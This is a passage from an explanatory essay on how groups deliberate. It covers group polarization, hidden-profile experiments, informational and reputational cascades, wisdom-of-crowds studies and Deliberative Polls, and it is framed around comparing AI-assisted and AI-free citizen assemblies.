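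The example of the abolitionists shows that distance from the middle is no measure of error, because the middle is only where opinion happens to be at a given time and place. It does not show that polarization leads to the truth. Slaveholders also talked among themselves and presumably hardened in the same way, and Sunstein counts Nazism and hate groups among the products of enclaves. It is better to compare abolitionists and slaveholders by the evidence that reached them. Abolitionist audiences heard people who had escaped from slavery, such as Frederick Douglass, describe it.

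Sunstein recommends giving enclaves room to talk and making sure that their members meet people who disagree. An AI-free body can do both by letting members who tend to be silent in mixed company meet separately first, and then bring their arguments to everybody. If the whole body then moves towards an extreme because it has heard something new, it has moved for a good reason.

### Moral questions without an answer key

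Almost everyone now agrees that slavery was wrong, but live moral questions have no agreed answer. The arithmetic of the five members is also hard to apply to such questions, because five people from the same culture may all have absorbed the same moral teaching, and it is not clear what would count as independent evidence that an act is wrong.

In *Many Heads Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2022), Anita Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami gave small groups dilemmas in which someone breaks a moral rule to benefit a larger number of people, such as sacrificing one person to save several. Participants judged each case privately, then together, then privately again. They were more utilitarian, meaning more willing to accept the harm for the greater benefit, when judging together than when judging privately before or after. In a second experiment, participants' anxiety fell during the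 discussion, and the researchers suggest that being in a group makes it less stressful to approve of breaking a rule.

An admirer of utilitarian reasoning might call this shift an insight, because calmer people can think about the numbers, while a critic might call it an error, because being in a group has dulled a proper reluctance to do harm. The shift did not last in the private judgments made afterwards, which counts somewhat against insight, since people persuaded by an argument usually stay persuaded for at least a few minutes. But judging alone again may also bring back the stress that distorted their judgment.

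Calling these answers "utilitarian" may also make them sound more impartial than they are. In *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) found that people who approve of the sacrifice in such dilemmas show no greater impartial concern for others. They tended to have more egocentric attitudes, identify less with humanity, and take a lenient view of clear moral transgressions. These differences between individuals do not explain why groups shift, but they make it harder to assume that a group that accepts more sacrifices cares more about the greater good.

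Other groups have moved the opposite way. *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making* reports that adults chose to do nothing more often in groups than alone, while adolescents answered similarly in both settings. The adult groups paid more attention to accountability than to other reasons. We can't yet call the group shift in these experiments an error or an insight, because we don't know which considerations caused it or whether the members still accept those considerations later.

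### Marks of error

Even without an answer key, organisers can check how a body reached its conclusion. Double counting is the easiest fault to define. To detect it, organisers can have each member write down before discussion how confident they are, why, and where they learned it. If five members at 70% relied on only two sources between them, their agreement supports about 84.5% confidence, and a group that finishes at 95% with no new evidence has counted some evidence more than once. The check will miss some double counting, because people forget where they learned things and two members with the same source may name different ones.

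Arguments that nobody voiced don't appear in a transcript, so organisers need a list to compare it with. They can compile the list from the briefing papers and the transcripts of replicate bodies, then put the missing arguments to the members and ask their views again. A large change means the first answer depended on the group not having heard those arguments. No change is harder to interpret because, as Sunstein notes, people who hear the other side sometimes become surer of their own. Somebody also has to decide which arguments belong on the list. Sunstein's answer is that people can often tell which views are reasonable without knowing which is right.

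A gap between public and private views is another sign that a move towards an extreme may be an error. In an experiment Sunstein describes, people who saw the majority as their own group endorsed its obvious mistake far more often in public than people who didn't, but the private answers of the two groups were about the same. Suppose an AI-free body of 25 votes 22 to 3 by a show of hands and 15 to 10 in a secret ballot an hour later. The open vote greatly overstates how much its members agree. Another secret ballot some weeks later would show whether their private views had lasted.

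Finally, an answer may depend on who happened to take part. Replicate bodies can reveal this, but a wide spread among them is weaker evidence of error than it seems. In the example with signals of 0, 1 and 2, Glaeser and Sunstein's formula makes the correct pooled estimate about 2.1 times the average of the members' separate estimates. Two such groups would therefore end about 2.1 times as far apart as their averages began, even if everyone reasoned perfectly. Replicate bodies that finish on opposite sides of a factual question are more worrying, because at least one of them must be wrong. On a question of value, they may do so because their members want different things.

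## Why do groups overlook what only one member knows?

Replicate bodies can also agree and all be wrong, because each may spend its time discussing what every member knows and leave out what only one member knows. Psychologists study this failure with tasks called hidden profiles.

Suppose that Farah, Goran and Hana must choose between the station site and the old school for a town's new clinic. All three know that land at the station site is cheap and that most buses stop there. Each also knows one advantage of the old school that the other two don't. Farah, a nurse, knows that its doors are wide enough for hospital beds. Goran, an electrician, knows that its wiring is new. Hana, who lives next door, knows that its car park is empty all day. All five facts are equally important.

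| | Advantages of the station | Advantages of the school | Better site |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Farah knows | 2 | 1 | Station |
| What Goran knows | 2 | 1 | Station |
| What Hana knows | 2 | 1 | Station |
| What they know together | 2 | 3 | School |

Farah, Goran and Hana would all vote for the station, whether by show of hands or secret ballot, so none of them would suspect a mistake. Telling one another what they knew would lead them to the right answer, whereas it led the five speakers in the earlier table to go too far.

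### The first experiment

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether real groups overlook what only one member knows. Students at Miami University read descriptions of three invented candidates for student body president, then met in groups of four to choose one. The full description of each candidate had 16 items. Each candidate had four bad points, but Candidate A had eight good points and the others had four each.

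In 18 groups, every member read everything. In the other groups, each of the four members read all four of A's bad points but only two of its eight good points. Each member had a different two, so together they had all eight. The researchers told everyone that other members might have information they lacked.

Candidate A won in 83% of the fully informed groups and in 18% of the 38 partly informed groups that reached a decision. Discussion did not help. Where the descriptions favoured candidate B, support for A fell from 25% of members before the discussion to 20% afterwards, while support for B rose from 61% to 75%. After the discussion, members remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had all read beforehand, but no more of the bad ones. Each of the seven partly informed groups that chose A had at least two members who had preferred A from the start.

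Many later studies have found the same result. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* summarises a 2012 meta-analysis in which Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 of them. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which every member had all the information.

Experienced decision-makers do no better than students. Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, gave a similar task to 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, in groups of three. Only 8 of the 42 groups that reached a decision chose the best candidate, whereas all eight board members who saw the complete profiles in a pre-test did. When two or three members of a group started with the same favourite, the group chose it 83% of the time. The board members were fairly confident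 in their decisions, and groups that chose wrongly were as confident as groups that chose correctly.

### The arithmetic of who mentions what

Part of the explanation needs no bias at all. As Larson, in *A Working ABM Example*, points out, only one person has to mention a fact for the whole group to hear it, so a fact that many people know has many chances of coming up. Suppose that each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability p, whatever the others do. Each of them stays silent with probability 1 − p, and all n of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the group hears the fact is therefore

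1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Members who know the fact | Chance that the group hears it, if p = 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 12 | 99% |

In the clinic example, the group needs to hear all three facts about the school. With p = 0.3, this happens 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time. Even if members mentioned 80% of what they know, the group would miss at least one fact about half the time.

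The table also shows why a bigger group is not an easy remedy. In a group of twelve, a fact that all twelve know is almost certain to be mentioned, but a fact known to one member still has a 30% chance. A bigger group also brings more facts that only one member knows, so more can go unmentioned. In hidden-profile experiments, larger groups have typically talked longer and spent a greater share of the time on what everybody knew, without making better decisions.

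The formula leaves out that people remind one another of things and that some talk far more than others. Even so, 0.3 is realistic for at least one recent experiment. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), groups of three chose a job candidate by text chat. The groups without an AI facilitator voiced on average 1.7 of the six private facts about the best candidate (28%), and 15 of the 46 groups agreed on that candidate.

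In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups had to work out which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. They talked more about what everyone knew, but only the amount of private information they discussed affected the quality of their decision.

### Hearing a fact is not enough

People can miss the best choice even when they have all the facts. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt had participants work alone. Each studied partial information about a personnel decision, then read the record of a group discussion in which the speakers had exchanged every fact. Participants still hardly ever found the best candidate if their initial information had favored another, because they judged the new facts in light of the preference they had already formed.

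A modest bias of this kind is enough to make someone prefer the worse site. Suppose Hana has heard everything and knows two advantages of the station and three of the school. She still leans towards the station, so she gives each fact for the school only 60% of its proper weight. The school then scores 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 against 2 for the station. Any reduction of more than a third would have the same effect. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), 281 groups worked on a hidden profile. Those with an AI facilitator shared more facts but did not decide significantly better, and this bias may be why.

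Repetition makes this worse. Members are more likely to repeat a fact they all know, and *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* attributes part of the failure to people not correcting for the repetition. If Hana hears four times that the land is cheap and once that the wiring is new, she may come to give the price of the land more weight. This is a milder form of the double counting that misled the readers of one newspaper article.

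### Who speaks up

People also have social reasons to stick to what everyone already knows. The others approve when someone mentions a familiar fact because they can confirm it, and some psychologists think that members rate one another as more capable for mentioning such facts. A member who raises an unfamiliar fact has to vouch for it alone, which is easier for a recognised expert or a leader than for someone who still has to earn the group's respect. Alsobay and colleagues list further reasons for silence, including nervousness about speaking and a tendency to leave the work to others.

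In the formula, such members have a lower p. This matters more because, on many public questions, useful facts are not spread evenly between confident and hesitant people. Suppose the only member of an assembly who has lived in a homeless shelter is also its least confident speaker, and mentions any given fact one time in ten. The assembly will then miss, on average, nine out of ten of the facts that only this person knows. Sunstein's case for letting quieter members meet on their own first, described earlier, is partly a response to this problem.

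Outnumbered members also struggle to change a group's decision, because the group often takes its first count of preferences as the answer. Among the board members in the Dutch experiment, a lone supporter of the best candidate prevailed in only 2 of 16 three-person groups, while two supporters prevailed in 5 of 7.

### Losing a fact and losing an opinion

A group can lose minority information without losing a minority opinion, though the two losses are easy to confuse because both happen when somebody says too little. In the clinic example, the group loses information even though all three people favour the station. A rule that protected dissenters would not help, because there are none. Farah may not realise that she is keeping anything back, since as far as she knows, the doors are a small point in favour of the worse site.

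A group can also share every fact and still leave some members' opinions out of its answer. Suppose a body of 25 has discussed a proposal until every member knows all the relevant facts, and on full consideration 20 members would rate it 8 out of 10 and five would rate it 2. The full-consideration position is the average, 6.8. If the five give way and the body reports a consensus of 8, its answer is 1.2 points too high.

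The remedies differ too. A secret ballot after the discussion can recover the five lost ratings, but it can't recover the width of the doors. Someone has to mention the width while the group can still use it, and procedures that draw out private facts aim to make this happen.

### Why disagreement helps

Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to bring out A's merits, because it gives people a reason to explain themselves, and facts come out in the explanations. In some of their groups, they arranged the descriptions so that two members would lean towards B and two towards C. But those groups chose A only 12% of the time, against 24% for the groups that the researchers had steered towards B alone. However, the descriptions controlled people's preferences only loosely, so many groups did not have the disagreement the researchers intended.

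Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, fixed this by asking people for their preferences first and using the answers to form the groups. Their 135 groups of three students chose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and the other three each had four good and six bad. In the hidden profiles, each member saw three good and three bad points about the best candidate, and four good and two bad points about each of the others.

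| Members' preferences before discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| No hidden profile: every member had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

The second row is the surprising one, because groups that disagreed did better even when no member was right. They talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for the other groups, and mentioned 71% of the facts, compared with 54%. In one group without disagreement, the members named their favourites, found that they matched, and stopped without mentioning any facts. A split of two against one helped as much as a three-way split.

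The difference between 7% and 26% is only just statistically significant, so its size is uncertain. The 62% may be partly due to individual skill, because the people who picked the best candidate from a misleading sheet may have been unusually good judges. The researchers could not assign that role at random.

Groups with a lone supporter of the best candidate succeeded 62% of the time here, compared with 2 groups in 16 among the Dutch board members. Both tasks came from the same template, but the conditions differed. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues told the students that each of them had unique information, and set no time limit. The board members had 15 minutes, took 11 on average, and were not told that their information differed. Disagreement probably helps mainly when people have time to pursue it and a reason to think that the other person knows something they don't. An appointed dissenter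 may provide some of the benefit. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate chose better than groups in free discussion, but had more personal friction.

### Did the experimenters rig the game?

A sceptic could say that hidden-profile tasks show only that groups fail when an experimenter gives every member the facts that favour the wrong option and divides the rest among them. Stasser and Titus describe a case in which seven facts favour A, four favour B, and each of three members knows a representative sample of them. The members prefer A both before and after they talk, and they lose little if they never mention their private facts. So a failure rate of around 80% applies when facts are distributed very unevenly, and is not an estimate of how often juries or assemblies go wrong.

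The other objections to the laboratory studies are weaker. One is that students have nothing at stake, but in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid participants so that everyone in a group wanted the same outcome, and most groups still chose the inferior option. The objection that participants are strangers has some force. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a crime to solve, and when the critical clues were private, groups of people who knew one another did better than groups of strangers. The familiar groups pooled what they knew, while the strangers combined their opinions. But members of a randomly drawn body also start as strangers, and may need their first weekend to get to know one another.

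The tendency does not depend on an artificial puzzle. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, in *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups, not all of which used hidden profiles. Groups that shared more private information performed better, with a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.32 for general openness in talking. Teams shared more when their members were alike, or when more of them could have reached the right answer alone, so the teams with the most to gain from sharing shared the least. *Making better decisions in groups* gives the example of a grant panel whose members come from different fields and may dwell on what they can all assess, such as an applicant's track record.

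Overlooking what only one member knows matters if the facts everyone knows favor one side and the private facts favor the other. On real questions, this can happen for ordinary reasons. An assembly might have to decide whether employers may film their staff all day. Every member has heard that cameras deter theft and settle disputes about accidents, because the companies that sell cameras advertise both. One member knows a colleague who stopped taking medication at work because every place to take it was filmed. Another once saw a manager use the recordings to find out who had talked to a union. A third ran a warehouse and lost her best people after the cameras went in. Each of them may think the story is an exception and not tell it, even though three such stories among 25 people picked at random are evidence of a pattern.

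The question is a hidden profile only if the members would accept those stories as reasons once they heard them. If they heard everything and still disagreed because some cared more about privacy and others about property, they would have a conflict of values that sharing facts could not settle. Many moral questions involve both unshared information and conflicting values. A group can also overlook an argument that only one member has thought of, just as it can overlook a fact.

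Groups may be especially likely to overlook what only one member knows when they discuss moral and policy questions, because people see these as matters of opinion. Stasser and Stewart (1992), in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, gave students a murder mystery and led some groups to believe that the evidence was sufficient to solve it, and others that they could only make a judgment. The first groups found the culprit more often. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch likewise found that groups favoured facts their members had in common more heavily on tasks without a demonstrably correct answer, though only four studies bear on that. An organiser who opens an assembly by saying there are no right or wrong answers may therefore discourage members from looking for what they have missed.

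Hidden profiles can also lead most replicate bodies to choose the station while one chooses the school, because each random draw brings in different private facts but the common facts are the same in every body. Among the partly informed groups in the 1985 experiment, 31 chose a worse candidate and 7 chose the best one. If an AI-assisted body also chooses the school, the organisers should find out what the members of both bodies knew before they attribute the disagreement to chance or to the AI.

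## How does a group follow its first speakers into a wrong answer?

Farah, Goran and Hana chose the worse site because nobody mentioned the facts that only one of them knew. A group can also waste private knowledge when later speakers decide that earlier ones probably know better. In an example from *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992), 100 people choose between two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone knows that the odds of being the better restaurant favour A over B by 51% to 49%. Each person also has an equally reliable private tip, and 99 of the 100 tips favour B.

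The one person whose tip favours A happens to choose first and picks A. The next person sees this, works out that the other tip cancels her own, and picks A because it is slightly better in general. She would have picked A whatever her tip was, so the person behind her learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision. All 100 end up in restaurant A, although anyone who knew all the tips would be almost sure that B was better.

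Economists call this an informational cascade. Each person in it makes the best choice given what they can see, so the group can reach a wrong answer without anyone being foolish or timid.

### How two speakers can decide for 25

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, worked out how often a cascade settles on the wrong answer. To apply their model to a meeting, suppose that a body of 25 must say whether an old bridge is safe. The bridge is unsafe, but the members begin with no idea either way. Each has a private impression, or signal, that is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. They speak in a fixed order and say only "safe" or "unsafe".

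Ivan speaks first and has only his own signal, so he reports it. Julia can infer his signal from his answer. If hers is the same, she agrees with him. If hers is different, the two signals cancel and she tosses a coin.

Karim speaks third. Suppose that Ivan and Julia have both said "safe". Karim knows that Ivan's signal was "safe" and that Julia's probably was, though she may have tossed a coin. Their answers make it about 75% likely that the bridge is safe, or odds of roughly 3 to 1. If Karim's own signal is "unsafe", it shifts those odds by 7 to 3 the other way, which still leaves "safe" about 57% likely. He therefore says "safe" whatever his signal. Lena, who speaks next, learns nothing from his answer, so she and everyone after her are in the same position as Karim.

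If Ivan and Julia disagree, their signals must have been different. These cancel, and Karim starts afresh as Ivan did.

| What Ivan and Julia say | How it comes about | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both "unsafe" (correct) | Both signals are right (49%), or only Ivan's is right and Julia's coin agrees with him (10.5%) | 59.5% |
| Both "safe" (wrong) | Both signals are wrong (9%), or only Ivan's is wrong and Julia's coin agrees with him (10.5%) | 19.5% |
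| They disagree | Their signals differ and Julia's coin favours her own | 21% |

The first two speakers start a correct cascade 59.5% of the time and a wrong one 19.5% of the time, for a total of 79%. If they start neither, the next two have the same chances, so a cascade has begun by the fourth speaker about 96% of the time. Of all cascades, 24.7% are wrong (19.5 ÷ 79).

| How the body decides | Chance of a wrong answer |
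|---|---|
| One person decides alone | 30% |
| 25 people answer in turn, hearing earlier answers | 24.7% |
| Three people judge independently and the majority wins | 21.6% |
| 25 people judge independently and the majority wins | 1.7% |

The 25 people who hear one another do worse than three people who answer independently. This is partly because people flip a coin when their evidence is evenly balanced. If they always followed their own signal instead, two matching answers would reflect two matching signals, and the chance of a wrong cascade would fall to 15.5%, still about nine times the error rate of an independent vote.

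### Broad agreement with little behind it

An observer of the meeting might hear all 25 members say "safe." If they had judged independently, the odds that they were right would be more than a billion to one. In the cascade, their agreement justifies only 75% confidence, because everyone after Julia would have said "safe" whatever their own evidence. On average, only two or three people's answers carry any information before a cascade begins.

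Karim and Lena count the evidence correctly, unlike the readers of one newspaper article, and know that they are only 57% sure when their own signals disagree with the earlier answers. An organiser who reports the group's near-unanimous verdict as strong evidence counts the same evidence more than once.

Bikhchandani and colleagues also showed that cascades are fragile, because even a very long one rests on little evidence. Suppose an engineer tells everyone that the bridge looks unsafe, and that such remarks are right only 60% of the time. The next member whose own signal is "unsafe" should then say so, even after a dozen people have said "safe". A correct cascade is just as easy to overturn. An AI adviser that gave the assisted body one such fact could therefore change its verdict while the AI-free body kept to the opposite one. One honest and rather weak piece of evidence from the AI would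 then have produced a wide gap between the two bodies.

A group can also do worse when its first speaker is better informed than the rest. If Ivan speaks first and his signal is right 71% of the time, while everyone else's is right 70% of the time, Julia and everyone after her should follow him even when their own signals disagree. The group is then right 71% of the time, compared with 75% when every signal, including Ivan's, is right 70% of the time. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, note that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority.

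Cascades occur outside meetings too. Their survey cites evidence that patients have turned down good kidneys for transplant because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so.

The model leaves out much of what people do when they deliberate. Ivan could say that he saw rust on the cables, and the others could judge that evidence. If everyone could see everyone's signals, people far enough down the line would almost certainly reach the right answer. Cascades also tend to disappear when people can give finely graded answers, because even a weak signal then shifts the answer slightly. So the model fits best when members go round the table giving yes-or-no verdicts, or when many of them say only that they agree with the last speaker. Research on hidden profiles suggests that members often keep their reasons to themselves even when free to give them.

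### Do people really ignore their own signals?

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). Students had to guess which of two urns they were drawing from. One urn held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other held the reverse. Each student in turn drew a ball, looked at it privately, put it back and announced a guess, earning two dollars if it was correct. In the main version, cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the early guesses made one possible, and some settled on the wrong urn.

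However, people do not follow others as readily as the theory predicts. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments of this kind. The average player went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were better than 2 to 1, although any odds above even would have justified it. When following others was best, players earned 53% of the possible payoff, little more than they would have earned by guessing.

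Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) argued in a comment on Weizsäcker's paper that he had exaggerated the problem. He had estimated how reliable the signals were from the results, although the experimenters had told the players the true figure. Using the true figure and 30,683 decisions, most of them the same as his, the three found that players followed others 60% of the time when they should have, not the 44% Weizsäcker had reported. Players began to go against their own signal more often than not when it was at least 61% likely to be wrong, or odds of about 1.6 to 1. The correction seems right, since the players knew the true figure, but even with it the players were biased towards their own signal.

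This bias can help the group. If Karim is only 57% sure of Ivan and Julia's answer, he would probably stick to his own signal by either estimate, and Lena could then learn something from his answer. Julia would probably follow her own signal instead of tossing a coin. But if Ivan's and Julia's answers each reveal a signal, Karim should be 70% sure of their answer even when his signal disagrees, and most people would then follow them. A bias of this size therefore makes wrong cascades rarer but doesn't prevent them.

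These players also knew exactly how reliable their signals were, which members of a public body seldom do. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite experiments from the 1950s in which people who were less certain of their judgment were more easily influenced by others. So a member who knows nothing about bridges may defer to earlier speakers sooner than a student who has just looked at a ball.

### When people know better but keep quiet

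People may also follow earlier speakers without believing them. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein distinguish informational cascades from reputational ones, in which people go along with an apparent majority to avoid disapproval. Each person who does so makes the majority look larger and makes it harder for the next person to disagree. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the two processes often reinforce each other, and use them to explain public scares such as the one in 1989 over Alar, a chemical American growers sprayed on apples.

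Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s show how strong this pressure can be even when the answer is obvious. As Sunstein recounts, Asch asked people to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Each sat with several others who were secretly working for him and sometimes gave the same wrong answer. People normally made mistakes less than 1% of the time, but 36.8% of the time when the group was wrong. One opponent had no effect, two raised the error rate to 13.6% and three to 31.8%, while larger majorities added little. A single ally who gave the right answer cut errors by three-quarters. Some participants said afterwards that they had thought their own eyes were at fault, so the pressure was partly informational. But people make far fewer such errors when they can answer privately, which suggests that many knew the right answer.

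The outcome of a reputational cascade can depend on who happens to be in the room. Sunstein, in *Fragmentation and Cybercascades*, draws on the sociologist Mark Granovetter's idea that people have different thresholds for joining in. Suppose that all 25 members of a body privately doubt a popular proposal. One will object whatever the others do, another will object once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to 24. The first objection brings out the next, and soon everyone has objected. If the member who needed one objection were replaced by someone with the same doubts who needed two, one person would object, nobody would join in, and the body would appear to support the proposal by 24 to 1, even though all 25 members privately doubted it.

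A secret ballot would reveal this cascade but not an informational one, because members of an informational cascade sincerely, if weakly, believe the answer they gave. Detecting an informational cascade would require a record of what members thought before anyone spoke.

The order of speaking in an ordinary meeting can cause both cascades at once. Suppose Ivan, a retired engineer, opens by saying that any competent person can see the bridge is safe. Julia has noticed cracks, but she agrees with him because she thinks he ought to know and because she doesn't want to look incompetent. Karim can't tell how much of her agreement is conviction and how much is politeness. If he takes it all for conviction, he will count it as evidence that the bridge is safe, without knowing about the cracks she saw.

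### Eight worlds with different hits

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested how much early choices matter by having separate groups of similar people choose among the same options. The 14,341 participants visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers assigned the others at random to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

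Every world began with no downloads, and different songs became hits in different worlds. When the researchers made the download counts more prominent by listing the songs in order of popularity, success became more unequal and harder to predict. The best songs, as measured by the choices of people who could not see the counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could end up almost anywhere. Watts later cited a song that ranked 26th by that measure but came first in one world and 40th in another.

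In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, the researchers reversed the songs' displayed popularity partway through. Most of the songs falsely presented as popular became more popular, though the best songs eventually recovered.

Early answers can sway political opinions as well as choices of songs. *The marginal majority effect* reanalyses an experiment on opinions that Michael Macy and colleagues published in 2019. Americans said whether they agreed with 20 statements on social issues. In eight separate worlds they could see whether Republicans or Democrats had so far supported each statement more, and in two control worlds they could not. A statement could become a Republican cause in one world and a Democratic one in another, depending on who answered first. Macy and colleagues had chosen issues on which the parties did not yet have well-known positions. Early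 answers would presumably matter much less on an old dispute such as abortion, but an assembly on a new technology is closer to Macy's case.

### Does seeing other people's estimates do harm?

So far, hearing others has mostly made groups worse, but this is less clear when people estimate a quantity and can revise their estimates. The average of many independent guesses is often close to the truth because errors in opposite directions cancel, an effect known as the wisdom of crowds.

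Jan Lorenz and colleagues, in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. The students worked in groups of 12 and gave five estimates for each question. Between rounds, some saw no information about the others' answers, some saw the average and some saw every estimate. Students who saw information about the others' answers grew more confident and their estimates moved closer together, but the group's average did not reliably get closer to the truth.

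Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola reached a more hopeful result in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017), with 1,360 participants. When each person saw the estimates of a few others and nobody was more visible than anyone else, the average became more accurate, because people whose first estimates were good tended to revise them less. When everyone saw the same central person, the average moved towards that person's estimate, which often made the average less accurate.

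Take four invented people who estimate a number whose true value is 100:

| | Estimates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing any others | 100, 140, 160, 200 | 150 |
| All move halfway to the average | 125, 145, 155, 175 | 150 |
| The same, but the most accurate person does not move | 100, 145, 155, 175 | about 144 |
| All move halfway to the person who said 200 | 150, 170, 180, 200 | 175 |

The estimates become less spread out in every case, but the average improves in only one. This helps reconcile the two sets of findings. Lorenz and colleagues were right that agreement and confidence can grow without any gain in accuracy, but the average can also improve, as Becker and colleagues found, if people who know more stick to their estimates and nobody dominates.

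In *The wisdom of partisan crowds* (2019), Becker, Ethan Porter and Centola tested groups made up entirely of Republicans or entirely of Democrats on factual questions where partisans tend to err in opposite directions. Seeing one another's estimates made these like-minded groups more accurate and brought the two parties closer together. This is a serious exception to the usual pattern of group polarization, but the participants exchanged numbers rather than arguments and earned money for accuracy. They were also anonymous, so their answers could not affect their reputations.

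A spoken meeting usually has a few dominant voices, so it resembles the network with a central person more than the network of equals. The benefit also depends on stubborn people being better informed, which is plausible when the question is the length of a border. On questions of value, nobody has shown that stubborn people are closer to the full-consideration position, and Sunstein's observation that extreme members tend to be stubborn suggests they may often be further from it.

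### What one body's answer owes to chance

The bridge model also shows how often chance alone can set an AI-assisted body and an AI-free body apart. Suppose both decide as Ivan, Julia and the others did, and the AI has no effect. One body will be right and the other wrong 2 × 0.247 × 0.753 = 37% of the time. If members judged independently and then voted, the figure would be about 3%. Real members give reasons and can change their minds, so 37% is not a forecast for an actual assembly. But the model does show that equally capable groups following the same rules can often reach opposite answers.

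The organisers of a single body could not detect this from inside it, because nearly all its members would agree with each other whether their answer was right or wrong. Running replicate bodies would probably reveal it. If ten AI-free bodies each decided about the bridge in this way, the chance that all ten gave the same answer would be only about 6%.

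## How far do better rules of discussion prevent these errors?

The 25 people judging the bridge answered in a fixed order and gave one-word verdicts. Organisers of a real assembly can do better, because they decide who sits together, what everybody reads, who chairs each table and how members vote. The Deliberative Poll is the most thorough attempt to do all of this well.

### Twenty-one Deliberative Polls

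A Deliberative Poll has other safeguards besides its random sample, balanced briefing papers and expert panels. Researchers assign members to small groups at random, and a trained moderator sits with each group. Nobody asks the members for a joint verdict. Moderators discourage shows of hands, and members record their opinions only in anonymous questionnaires before and after the discussions.

The political scientists who analysed 21 of these polls put every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and measured three changes in each small group. Let M₁ and M₂ be the mean of a group's ratings before and after discussion, and s₁ and s₂ the corresponding standard deviations.

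- Homogenization is s₁ − s₂, the amount by which members' ratings became less spread out.
- Polarization is S × (M₂ − M₁), where S is +1 if the group began above 0.5 and −1 if it began below. It is positive when the average moves towards the nearer extreme.
- Domination is T × (M₂ − M₁), where T is +1 if the group's advantaged members began above its average and −1 if they began below. It is positive when the whole group moves towards what its men, or its richer or better-educated members, thought at the start.

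The AI-free body in the first section's example, which rose from 6.0 to 7.5 on a scale of 0 to 10, would have a polarization score of +0.15. The polls yielded 2,601 cases, each pairing one group with one issue, from 372 groups with 5,736 members in total.

| Change | Share of cases in which it occurred | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 59.5% | +0.013 |
| Polarization | 45.4% | −0.022 |
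| Domination, by type of advantage | 44.7% to 48.5% | −0.015 to +0.008 |

In the Deliberative Polls, groups shifted towards the middle by an average of slightly less than a quarter of a point out of ten, although the average person's rating changed by about two points. In the Colorado experiment, by contrast, 26 of 30 discussions polarized.

The political scientists conclude that members mostly weighed the merits of the arguments, because groups would polarize and homogenize far more than half the time if people were mainly seeking approval and avoiding disagreement. Weighing the merits can move people either way, because it corrects whatever distorted their views beforehand. Someone who has heard only one side's news for years should move towards the middle, while someone who is near the middle only because they have never thought about the question should move away from it. If the two distortions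 are about equally common, groups that weigh the merits will polarize about half the time.

But groups whose opinions changed at random would also polarize about half the time. The result is therefore good evidence against a strong, predictable drift to extremes, but much weaker evidence that groups moved towards their full-consideration positions. The slight moderation may also be partly an artefact of asking twice. If a group appears to start at 0.7 because several members happened to tick a higher box than usual, it will look more moderate the second time even if nobody has talked. The analysis compared members before and after discussion, with no comparison group that only filled in the questionnaires.

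Two later online Deliberative Polls, held with the technology company Meta, had such a comparison group. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analysed them in *Beyond Polarization*. The 2022 poll, on the metaverse, had 6,342 participants in 32 countries, and the 2023 poll, on generative AI, had 1,529. An automated queue gave each speaker up to 45 seconds but offered no opinions. In the 2022 poll, people who only answered the questionnaires disagreed less the second time on 69 of the 71 questions. Those who deliberated disagreed less on 43 questions and more on 28. Answering a questionnaire twice evidently reduces disagreement, and discussion can undo that by showing people what they disagree about.

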